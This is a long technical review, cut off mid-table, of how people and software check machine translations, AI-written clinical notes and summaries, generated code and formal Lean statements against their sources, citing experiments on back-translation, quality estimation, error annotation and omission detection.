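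The program answered 70.0 percent of questions correctly when participants had highlights and 64.6 percent when they had no aid. But participants with highlights scored the fewest points, averaging 38.5 compared with 46.9 for those without an aid, because they often used points to retranslate any sentence with a highlight. A written transcript of the French led to a higher average score, 49.8 points, with 68.0 percent of questions answered correctly. Many of the retranslations prompted by highlights were unnecessary, even though the software that made the highlights had the correct English text, which it would not have in ordinary use. Each group had only 15 people.

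### More confidence in much the same text

Unlike the physicians, people who write a message for translation can reword the source. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers write web-form requests, such as a special request to a hotel. A system translated each message into Czech or Estonian as they typed. For some messages, they also saw a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, highlights on the English words that had probably caused errors, or a combination of these. When satisfied, they rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated its quality on the same scale.

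Back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. People who had only a back-translation reported an average confidence of 4.15, while those who had only highlights reported 2.84, yet the quality of their translations was almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13. Over the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was 0.14.

Rewording sometimes worked. One person wrote "I teach my son English", and in the Czech translation the son was an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. Another person replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech translation got worse.

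Zouhar and colleagues compared the final version of some messages with a complete earlier draft. When people had only a back-translation, the final translation matched their own English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had, but their English matched the request they were supposed to make 0.24 points less well. The overall improvement was 0.11 points and not significant. People had apparently found wording that translated more accurately but was further from what they needed to ask. Someone who rewords a medical instruction to get a clean back-translation should therefore also check the new English against the original intention.

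### Why the experiments reached different results

Back-translation revealed dangerous errors to physicians, helped people decide what to share with a neighbour, and made web users more confident without improving their messages. These results are compatible because the experiments used different tasks, errors and measures of success.

| | Physicians | Neighbour | Web forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Give a translation to a patient or withhold it | Share a translation or ask for review | Write and reword a message |
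| Translations | 13 of 28 inadequate, with natural errors | 10 of 20 bad, mostly with planted errors | Average quality 4.2 out of 5 |
| Main measure | Right decisions weighted by confidence | Right decisions, with and without weighting | Confidence and the quality of the final text |

Finding an error lets a user withhold a translation but isn't enough to repair it. A web user who noticed a wrong back-translation still had to find English that the system could translate correctly. Most of the messages also had good translations from the start, which left little room for improvement. For these messages, a rise in confidence was often justified even though the text stayed the same, but such a rise is dangerous when the back-translation hides an error.

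The mix of good and bad translations in the sample affects which aid seems best. The physicians' labels did well on adequate translations, which made up just over half of the sentences. Back-translation would have looked better if more of the sentences had contained dangerous errors. A sample closer to ordinary discharge notes would contain mostly adequate translations, so the labels would probably have looked even better while missing the same dangerous errors.

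Confidence-weighted accuracy also treats every sentence as equally important. A physician who withholds a good translation of "drink plenty of fluids" loses as many points as one who hands over the wrong antibiotic instructions with the same confidence. That makes sense for measuring general judgment, but in a hospital a wrong dose may injure the patient, while withholding a good translation usually leads to a delay or a call to an interpreter.

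The hospital would therefore do better to start with back-translation than with a label, and to get help if the back-translation shows any change in a drug, dose, number or negation. It could add question tables for sentences with several figures, because figures are easy to swap. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining labels with back-translation, but only the web-form experiment combined aids, and it used neither labels nor question tables. Under the US rule on machine translation in health care, a qualified human translator would normally have to review the instructions anyway. The aids could help that translator decide which sentences to check first, but the translator should still check the rest, even if their back-translations look clean.

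## Automatic detection of meaning errors

A quality label on a translated discharge note is only as reliable as the software that assigns it. That software is usually a quality estimation model trained on translations that people have rated. A newer alternative is a general language model instructed to mark errors as a professional annotator would.

### Models trained on human ratings

Developers build a quality estimation model in four steps:

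1. They collect source texts, translations and the scores that annotators gave those translations.
2. The model converts each source and its translation into numbers that represent the pair.
3. A final layer turns those numbers into a predicted score.
4. Training adjusts the model over many examples to reduce the prediction error, such as (predicted score − human score)².

This training only requires the model to predict the score, and how well the translation reads is often a good clue to that. The model doesn't have to match *höchstens* ("at most") with a phrase in the translation.

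*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two models based on Google's Gemma 3. MetricX-25 scores a translation, and GemSpanEval lists the wrong phrases in it, with a type and severity for each. If a wrong phrase appears twice in the text, GemSpanEval includes enough neighbouring words to show which occurrence is wrong. An older model, xCOMET, instead labels each piece of the translation as correct or as part of an error.

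### Language models as annotators

*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) presented AutoMQM, which prompts a language model to mark errors in the manner of MQM. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, split this job into three and give the model only the text it needs for each:

- To check accuracy, the model gets the source and the translation and marks mistranslations, additions, omissions and untranslated text.
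- To check fluency, it gets only the translation, which keeps questions of meaning out of the judgment.
- To check consistency, it gets the whole translated document and looks for names and terms that change.

The model rates each error from 1 to 4, and software subtracts the ratings from zero. If the model rates "at least" in the medicine leaflet as a 4 and marks nothing else, the sentence scores −4.

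Language models are bad at counting characters, so software has to locate the words they mark as errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, four models gave the words they marked as errors and the positions of those words in the text. For every model, at least 80 percent of the positions did not match the words.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compared models' marks with those of professional linguists on English–Russian translations. They used a score that combines precision with the detection rate:

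*F1* = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 27 to 39 percent depending on the prompt. Adding examples marked by ordinary WMT annotators lowered the best result to 37 percent, while adding two examples on which several experts had agreed raised it to 45 percent. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) reports that narrow criteria for error types can miss real errors, while very broad ones often add false alarms.

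### Finding omissions by shortening the source

An omission leaves no wrong words to mark in the translation. In 2022, Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich proposed a way to find omissions with an ordinary translation model, which can calculate how probable a translation is, given its source text.

Suppose the leaflet's warning about an empty stomach is missing, and the translation says only "Take no more than two tablets a day." The software works like this:

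1. It calculates the probability of this translation given the full German sentence.
2. It deletes one phrase from the German and calculates the probability again.
3. If the translation has become more probable, the deleted phrase is probably missing from it.
4. It repeats the test for every phrase that it can delete without breaking the sentence.

*Omission score* = log P(translation | shortened source) − log P(translation | full source)

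A positive score suggests an omission. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation, which uses natural logarithms.

| Phrase deleted from the German | Probability with full source | Probability with shortened source | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nicht auf nüchternen Magen* ("not on an empty stomach") | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| *täglich* ("daily") | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −2.3 |

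The short translation is much more probable when the warning is deleted from the German, so the software flags the warning as missing from the translation. Deleting *täglich* makes the translation less probable, because nothing in the German then corresponds to "a day". To look for additions, the software can swap the two texts and delete phrases from the translation instead.

The method needs no training examples of omissions. But it will raise false alarms when a translator has sensibly left out a redundant word. It may also miss an omission that the translation model tends to make, because the model will assign the incomplete translation a high probability.

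### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can test a detector by changing one thing in a correct translation. Suppose a correct translation of a hospital letter says "Dr Weber will operate at 6:30. Do not take aspirin."

| Planted error | Altered letter |
|---|---|
| Number | "Dr Weber will operate at 7:30. Do not take aspirin." |
| Negation | "Dr Weber will operate at 6:30. Take aspirin." |
| Name | "Dr Weaver will operate at 6:30. Do not take aspirin." |
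| Omission | "Dr Weber will operate at 6:30." |

A common test is to count how often a detector scores the correct version above the faulty one. A detector can pass by giving the correct letter 0.91 and the faulty one 0.90, but a hospital that accepts anything above 0.8 would accept both letters. The hospital needs to know the detection rate on altered letters and the false alarm rate on correct ones at the limit it will use.

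AskQE was worse at detecting planted omissions and additions than at detecting reversed meanings, and omissions are also difficult for language models that mark errors in real translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared four models with human annotators on German and English translations from 2023. A model's mark counted as a match only if it overlapped a human mark and had the same type or severity.

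| Kind of error | F1 between human annotators | F1 between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 37% | 32–37% |
| Omission | 36% | 6–30% |
| Addition | 26% | 11–21% |
| Untranslated text | 12% | 0% |
| Any major error | 45% | 31–43% |
| Any minor error | 33% | 12–17% |

The models agreed with annotators on mistranslations almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The best model on omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 30 percent, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 6 percent. The models may have found more omissions than the table shows, because a model got no credit for finding an omission if it called it a mistranslation, and stronger models now exist.

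Many of WMT's Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The same four models also gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, even though the prompt required a score of zero for a translation in the wrong language or variant.

Other test sets check for false alarms. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes one called GAMBIT+, in which the source mentions a person's occupation but not their gender. The target language requires a choice, so each source has two translations, one masculine and one feminine. The two should get nearly the same score, but all the scorers tested gave them significantly different ones. The average gap was under 4 percent for some scorers and over 100 percent for one.

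Translations of equal quality can also get different scores in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found this by testing nine scorers on translations of controlled quality. A hospital should therefore not assume that a pass mark set for Spanish will work for Vietnamese.

### How detectors compare with human annotators

At WMT in 2025, software had to mark the exact characters that were wrong. Lavie and colleagues compared the software's marks with one annotator's, and used a second annotator as a benchmark. GemSpanEval had the highest average F1, at 13.5 percent, with a detection rate of 11 percent and a precision of 28 percent. An entry based on OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had a higher detection rate, 20 percent, but a lower precision, 10 percent.

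Lavie and colleagues report an average of 47.5 percent for the second annotator, but their figures for the 14 language pairs with a second annotator average 40.0 percent. GemSpanEval averages 13.0 percent on the same pairs. Even 40 percent overstates how consistent people usually were, because in four of the pairs annotators often marked whole segments as wrong, for example when the translation was in the wrong dialect or script. Without those four pairs, the second annotator averages 27 percent and the best automatic entry 11 percent. For English into Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12 percent.

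Exact matching is a strict test for both software and people. *In the Blind* (2026) applied a looser test, based on overlap, to 542 of the best translations from the same campaign. xCOMET's flags overlapped 46 percent of the errors that annotators marked, but only 20 percent of its flags overlapped a marked error.

Newer models do much better than the 2025 systems. Popov and colleagues had three professional linguists independently mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 campaigns. They used two of the linguists' marks as separate answer keys and compared the third linguist's marks and the software's with each key. "Serious" errors are those in the top two of five severity levels.

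| Who or what marked the errors | Detection rate, all errors | Detection rate, serious errors | Precision, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| Original WMT annotators | 12% | 27% | 62% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18% | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older MQM prompt | 25% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 with the new prompt | 52% | 75% | 46% |
| Three models, with their marks merged | 60% | 82% | 46% |

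The merged marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched more of the linguists' serious errors than another linguist's marks did, with about the same precision. They cost about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with $48,920 for one linguist.

These are rates of agreement, since nobody has a complete list of the real errors. Popov and colleagues developed the method on English–Russian, which may inflate its results for that pair. But it also beat a second annotator on older translations, with an F1 of 40 percent against 36 for English–German and 50 percent against 43 for Chinese–English.

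WMT's own annotators marked only 12 percent of the errors that the linguists marked (see their row in the table), which helps explain why detectors score so poorly at WMT. Many apparent false alarms in a WMT test may be real errors that the annotators missed. When Popov and colleagues tested the merged marks against WMT's 2025 annotations for English–Italian, the detection rate was 70 percent but the precision was only 10.5 percent. A hospital cannot tell from the precision figure whether its staff would mostly be checking false alarms or real errors that the annotators missed.

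Scoring whole segments also remains difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared scores on the 2025 translations in 44 combinations of language pair and subject area. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other in eight combinations, and significantly worse in 20. In Popov and colleagues' study, the merged system agreed with a linguist about which of two translations was more accurate 68 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for another linguist. When they ranked translations by MQM score, the system agreed 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for another linguist.

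WMT changed its test for 2026 so that a missed or falsely marked major error counts four times as much as a minor one, and detectors report omissions in a separate field. Kim and colleagues described their entry before WMT released the human annotations, so they could report how it ranked translation systems but not how often it was right.

### Rewarding fluency

A detector that mostly rewards good writing will miss the same errors that readers miss. The 2025 campaign included a scorer, Sentinel-cand, that receives only the translation, so it cannot check whether "at least" should be "at most". The table compares it with other scorers across 14 language pairs. Segment accuracy is how often a scorer agreed with an annotator on whether one translation of a source was better than, worse than or as good as another. The system score measures agreement on which translation systems are better overall.

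| Scorer | What it sees | Segment accuracy | System score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Translation and a human reference | 55.8% | 79.1% |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 53.3% | 81.1% |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 52.4% | 68.1% |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | Source and translation | 48.9% | 84.9% |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 48.4% | 52.6% |

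COMETKiwi, a 2022 quality estimation model that uses the source, did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which does not. Even GEMBA-v2, a prompted language model, was only four points better than Sentinel-cand on segments. These scorers may make little use of the source, or annotators' scores for single segments may be too inconsistent for careful checking to show much benefit. The much larger gap between GEMBA-v2 and Sentinel-cand in the system scores supports the second explanation, at least for GEMBA-v2.

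A test set called CoDrift gives more direct evidence about trained models. Its translations start correctly and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi, MetricX and similar models often gave such translations high scores.

Kim and colleagues' separate accuracy check is a sensible response because it keeps good style from making up for a wrong dose. Popov and colleagues' results are more reassuring, since a detector that relied only on style could hardly have matched 82 percent of the serious errors the linguists marked. But they did not report separate results for errors in fluent sentences, which could make up much of the 18 percent the detector missed.

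### Shared blind spots

A language model that misreads "turned to NeXT Computer" as a change of job when it translates may miss the same mistake when it checks the translation. Using several models helps only if at least one of them catches the error. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) tested this on translations involving Arabic dialects. Agreement between models was a modest guide to which marked errors were real. A randomly chosen real error had more agreement than a randomly chosen false alarm 70 to 74 percent of the time. But a consensus of all eleven systems in the competition scored slightly lower than the single system under test, because agreement cannot reveal an error that no system has marked.

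Popov and colleagues compared several ways of adding a second check to a model's error marks. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own marks and added any it had missed, the detection rate rose from 52 to 58 percent, but precision fell from 46 to 41 percent. Merging marks from three different models gave an F1 of 52.1 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for merging three runs of the same model and 48.7 percent for a single run. Most of the gain over a single run therefore came from merging several attempts, and using different models added a smaller amount. Claude Opus 4.6 did the merging in both cases, so even the result for repeated runs depended partly on a second model.

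A quality model can also overrate translations from systems trained to get high scores from it, and some developers train their systems this way. When Lavie and colleagues removed systems that might have been trained like this, the system score of COMET-22, a popular model for such training, rose from 70.9 to 77.0 percent. The score of YiSi-1, an unlikely target for tuning, barely changed. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore avoid one that the translation system's developers used in training.

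It is harder to tell whether language models favour their own translations. Kim and colleagues' system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 near the top, but GPT-5.5 may simply translate well. The system also seemed to favour human translations that had started as machine output. In the two language pairs that had both post-edited translations and translations written from scratch, it ranked the post-edited ones first and the others fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the post-edited texts may have been more polished, or that the model may penalise translations less when they stay close to the structure of the source. A fair test would have each model check its own and other models' translations, with expert marks for all of them.

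### Scores that hide a grave error

Automatic scores, like MQM scores, can hide a serious error in a long text because many detectors average their scores across sentences. SEGALE-QE, another 2025 entry, scores each sentence from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst) and gives a missing sentence 25. If one sentence in 50 is missing and the rest are perfect, the average is 0.5.

Averaging also explains how GPT-4.1 can have the highest system score in the table above but do worse than Sentinel-cand on segments. Over hundreds of segments, many of its scoring mistakes cancel out. This can help a company choose between two translation systems, but it doesn't help a hospital check one letter.

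Software could instead hold back any text with a major error, much as many organizations fail any translation with a critical one, but this makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a detector wrongly reports a major error in 5 percent of correct segments, and these false alarms are independent, it will hold back 87 percent of error-free 40-segment texts. Automatic flags should therefore be used to show a reviewer which sentence to check, not to reject the whole text, which is a good reason to choose a detector that marks errors over one that only gives a score.

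### Looking for errors in a model's reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they translate. The reasoning is often in English, so a doctor who cannot read the translation could look there for mistakes. In an example from *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026), a model translating "a chick's down" into Spanish chose *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (soft feathers) in its reasoning, then used the wrong word in the translation.

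Bao and Carpuat had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 checked every step of the models' written reasoning against the source, the translation and the earlier steps. Bao and Carpuat ran this check five times and counted errors flagged at least three times, excluding mistakes that the translating model corrected later in its reasoning. Qwen had at least one flagged error in 73 percent of its reasoning traces, and Ministral in 80 percent.

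For Qwen's Urdu and Spanish translations, three bilingual specialists per language then checked the flags on 30 sentences.

| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with a major meaning error | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Flagged reasoning errors | 189 | 58 |
| Flags confirmed as errors | 93% | 50% |
| Confirmed or borderline errors reflected in the translation | 41% | 84% |

The flags were most accurate in Urdu, but they were least useful there because almost every translation was wrong, and a reader could have rejected them all without looking at the reasoning. In Spanish, most translations were good and a reader needs help finding the bad ones, but half of the flags were not confirmed. Some marked reasonable word choices as errors, or ambiguities that were already in the English.

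By a rough calculation from these figures, about 39 percent of the Urdu flags and 45 percent of the Spanish flags pointed to a confirmed or borderline error that carried over into the translation. The flags could still help a reviewer decide where to look first. But Bao and Carpuat did not measure how many wrong translations came with reasoning that looked sound, so the study gives no detection rate.

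Their attempts to repair the reasoning are another reason not to trust a clean trace. When they deleted a flagged step and had Qwen translate again, they resolved fewer than 7 percent of the errors in any language, so Qwen's translations apparently depended little on individual steps. With Ministral, small edits resolved 41 to 60 percent. Having the models redo the reasoning from the faulty step onward resolved 50 to 63 percent of Qwen's errors but usually made the translations worse overall.

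Larger models may reason more reliably, and specialists checked only two of the seven languages. A reader who knows no Spanish has good reason to ask for help when an odd remark about pen nibs appears in a text about chicks. Even if the reasoning looks sound, someone still has to compare the translation with its source.

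## Checking AI summaries, notes, code and formal mathematics against their sources

Checking a doctor's note that software has drafted from a consultation is much like bilingual revision, even when the conversation and the note are both in English, because someone has to compare the note with what the doctor and patient said. Computer programs and formal mathematics also have sources, and each needs a reviewer who understands both the source and what was produced from it.

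| | Source | Output | Who can do the job of a bilingual reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note or summary | The consultation or the patient's records | The note or summary | A clinician with the recording, transcript or records |
| Code | What the user asked for and meant | The program | A programmer who knows what the user wants |
| Formal mathematics | The theorem as mathematicians write it | The theorem in a formal language | A mathematician who also reads that language |

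A clinician may not have time to read a long transcript. A person who asks for a program may have left out requirements that seemed obvious. A mathematician may know a theorem well without knowing the formal language.

### Error types for summaries

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten error types to check AI summaries of financial texts, and these types also suit summaries of medical texts. Suppose a letter reads: "Mrs Hill's scan on 3 March showed a shadow on her left lung. Dr Rao thinks it is probably an old scar and wants another scan in June." The table matches each error type with the closest kind of translation error.

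| Error in the summary | Example | Closest translation error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | "Mrs Hill thinks it is probably an old scar." | Mistranslation |
| Numerical error | "The scan was on 13 March." | Mistranslation |
| Negation flip | "The scan showed no shadow." | Mistranslation |
| Temporal confusion | "The June scan showed a shadow." | Mistranslation |
| Merging claims | "Dr Rao saw an old scar on 3 March." | Mistranslation |
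| Over-generalisation | "Mrs Hill's scans show lung problems." | Mistranslation (wording too general) |
| Detail fabrication | "The shadow is 4 mm wide." | Addition |
| Causal fabrication | "Smoking caused the shadow." | Addition |
| Unsupported inference | "Mrs Hill does not have cancer." | Addition |
| Omission of qualifiers | "The shadow is an old scar." | Omission |

The ten types are for false or unsupported claims, so none of them covers a summary that leaves out the June scan. Other typologies include omissions. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, has separate types for a missed turn and a missed conversation. *HAD* (2025) lists "undertranslation" as another name for information omission.

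Omission is harder to define for a summary than for a translation, because a summary has to leave out most of the source. Dropping the June scan is an error only because the scan matters, and reviewers can disagree about what matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, two models reached 0.66.

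*HALoGEN* (2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not support it, even if the claim is true. Translators apply the same standard. The paper also reports that modern language models seldom make grammatical errors in summaries but often get names wrong or misdescribe what happened.

Real clinical summaries contain the same types of error. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer found a summary that described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Another summary reported a negative examination result as positive. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that changed the severity of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe". Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial note-writing products recorded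 physical examinations for telephone consultations.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors in AI-written notes. Their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), found that omissions made up a much smaller share of errors, partly because its checking panel confirmed only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications. The study examined 565 notes from the three products and found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of them. Error rates depend heavily on who checks the notes. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes.

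### How many errors clinicians catch

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could help clinicians review AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews with the source in front of them. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In 37 randomly chosen reviews, the software flagged likely omissions and unsupported claims.

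| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Average time per review | 11.4 min | 11.3 min |

Without help, the clinicians found half of the omissions, about the same share that Ipsen and Dam's revisers found in a Danish translation. Individual clinicians found 70, 63 and 20 percent, and results also varied widely among the revisers.

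The rise from 50 to 79 percent overstates the benefit of the flags because it counts every omission that the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The increase in omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves was not statistically significant. According to GPT-5's assessment of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without flags. The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence that they improved the final summaries.

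The clinicians also highlighted far too many sentences, about 33 per review, and only 15 percent of these were omissions according to the answer key. GPT-5 produced that key, and clinicians who labelled some of the documents themselves did not fully agree with each other. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

Physicians did worse in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors for them to find. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. In Popović's study, by contrast, people who read translations without the source found omissions much harder to notice than other errors. The physicians still missed most errors of both kinds, so reviewers who concentrate on false statements can't expect to notice omissions anyway.

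Some fabrications are easy for experienced readers to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians used the drafts to write discharge notes, and all but the least experienced removed the splint and dressing. One fabrication is too little evidence to judge detection rates in general. The audit is more informative about omissions, because the physicians left out the same six items 58 percent of the time when they wrote their notes by hand. Physicians probably do not consider many of the "missing" items worth recording.

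Other fabrications remain after editing. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by physicians and some by a language model, and made over 20 percent fewer edits to the AI drafts. Senior doctors then judged both sets of edited summaries equal in overall quality, but rated the AI-drafted ones about one point worse for fabrication on a ten-point scale. Most of the fabrications were minor, and some were awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

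*For the record*, a review of the research, reports a much more encouraging result for speech recognition, where human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Misheard words often make no sense in context, so this figure may be a poor guide to how many errors people catch in fluent notes. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

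Surveys are even less useful for measuring detection, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44 percent of 141 British general practitioners who used AI note-writing said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation.

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar weakness. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 of them and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Researchers commonly measured how much the clinicians changed, which doesn't show whether they caught the errors. A doctor who rewrites the greeting and shortens the explanation but leaves a wrong dose in place would still count as having edited heavily. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg wrote in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that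 no study had measured whether doctors in training catch the errors in AI-written notes. They propose training these doctors on notes with planted errors and recording how many of each type the doctors find.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

A reviewer who asks "Is anything missing?" has nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges, language models that read a transcript and a note and report errors, have serious trouble detecting omissions. They took correct notes and added, altered or removed one fact in each, then tested whether eight versions of an AI judge would score the faulty note lower than the correct one. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions did not make the judges good enough to use.

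Breaking the task into smaller questions did help. For Mrs Hill's letter, the method would work like this:

1. List the facts in the source without looking at the summary: a shadow on the left lung, Dr Rao's view that it is probably an old scar, and a second scan in June.
2. Turn each fact into a question with a definite answer, such as "Does the summary say that Mrs Hill needs another scan in June?"
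3. Look for the answer in the summary, and flag any fact that is missing.

A reviser does much the same by going through each source sentence piece by piece. With one version of this method, software flagged 24.6 percent of notes that had an omission and 2.7 percent of correct notes. A cheaper, single-step version flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. Both detection rates are low, and both versions failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it.

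On real notes from the three commercial products, the first of the same two versions flagged 52 percent of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22 percent of the notes in which an earlier search had found nothing wrong. The second version flagged 85 percent and 44 percent. A clinic would need to test any such tool on its own notes before deciding how many flags to act on.

Fox and colleagues tested software, so it is unclear how much a list of facts would help a clinician. Listing every fact would also take too long in most consultations. Clinicians could start by checking for what the products tested in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* left out most often: patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had described.

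Reviewers should check an AI-written note against the consultation transcript, because clinicians' own notes can differ from what was said. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. By this strict standard, the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A reviewer who relies on a clinician's note instead of the transcript may mark correct statements as errors and miss facts that both notes omit.

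### Describing code in words and writing it again

Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI system for a program that lists "patients who have not had a blood test in the past year". The system writes one that lists patients whose most recent blood test was more than a year ago.

| Patient | Last blood test | Belongs on the list | Program lists the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Three months ago | No | No |
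| Ben | Two years ago | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Never | Yes | No |

The program runs without an error message and produces a sensible-looking list. This is the equivalent of fluency in a translation, and the manager can't learn anything about Chloe from it.

A manager who cannot read code can use a round-trip check. A language model that has not seen the request describes the program in words, and the manager compares the description with the request. This is a form of back-translation, and it can hide errors in the same way. For example, if the manager asked for patients without a blood test in the past year and the program lists the wrong patients, the model may still write "lists patients without a blood test in the past year", and the manager would miss the error.

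Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, test a model's description of a piece of code by having the model write new code from the description alone. If the new code does the same thing as the original, the description has probably kept what matters. Researchers usually judge whether two programs do the same thing by running tests on them, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out.

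The result for the clinic's program depends on the description and on what the model does with it.

| Description of the faulty program | New program | Comparison of the two programs |
|---|---|---|
| "Lists patients whose last blood test was over a year ago" | Also leaves Chloe out | No difference. The manager has to notice the problem in the wording. |
| "Lists patients without a blood test in the past year" | Includes Chloe | Different results. The error comes to light. |
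| "Lists patients without a blood test in the past year" | Makes the same mistake and leaves Chloe out | No difference. The error stays hidden. |

Using a different model to write the second program should make the last outcome less likely, though two models can share a misunderstanding. The test data also needs to include cases where the two programs could differ. If every patient in the data has had at least one blood test, both programs will give the same list.

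Round-trip checks can also raise false alarms. The regenerated program may differ from a correct original because the description left out a detail, such as how to treat a test from exactly a year ago. If the description instead goes through the program line by line, a model can reproduce the code perfectly, but the manager may learn little from reading it.

Allamanis and colleagues designed their check to compare AI models without having people write tests for every task. Its scores correlated strongly with models' results on existing coding tests. But the calculation doesn't use the user's request, so a high score shows that a model can describe and rewrite code consistently, not that a particular program does what its user wanted.

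The same limit applies to a test in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) of a tool that wrote code to answer questions about tables of data. The tool described its code to the user, who could edit the description and run it again. The researchers left each description unedited and counted how often the second run produced the same code and the same results. The test counts a success even when the code from both runs reflects the same misreading of the question.

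Unlike a translation, a program can also be run on a case with a known answer. The manager knows that a patient who has never had a blood test belongs on the list, so she or he can add an invented patient with no tests and check whether the program lists them. This takes less skill than reading code and does not depend on another model's description. It finds only the mistakes that the manager thinks to test for, so a programmer should still compare the code with the request if an error could harm a patient.

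### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then checks every step. AI systems now write many such proofs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a researcher named Alexeev used ChatGPT and an AI prover called Aristotle to produce Lean proofs for about ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with very little human help. Nobody has to reread such a proof to know that it proves the formal statement, but a person still has to check whether that statement means the same as the original theorem.

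Take a rule from school algebra: for real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *ab* = *ac* and *a* is not zero, then *b* = *c*. In Lean, it can look like this:

`theorem cancel (a b c : ℝ) (ha : a ≠ 0) (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c`

The first brackets declare the three letters as real numbers, the next two contain the conditions, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Lean would accept all three faulty versions below as properly written statements.

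| Change | Translation error | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out *a* ≠ 0 | Omission | No. If *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, then *ab* = *ac* but *b* ≠ *c*. |
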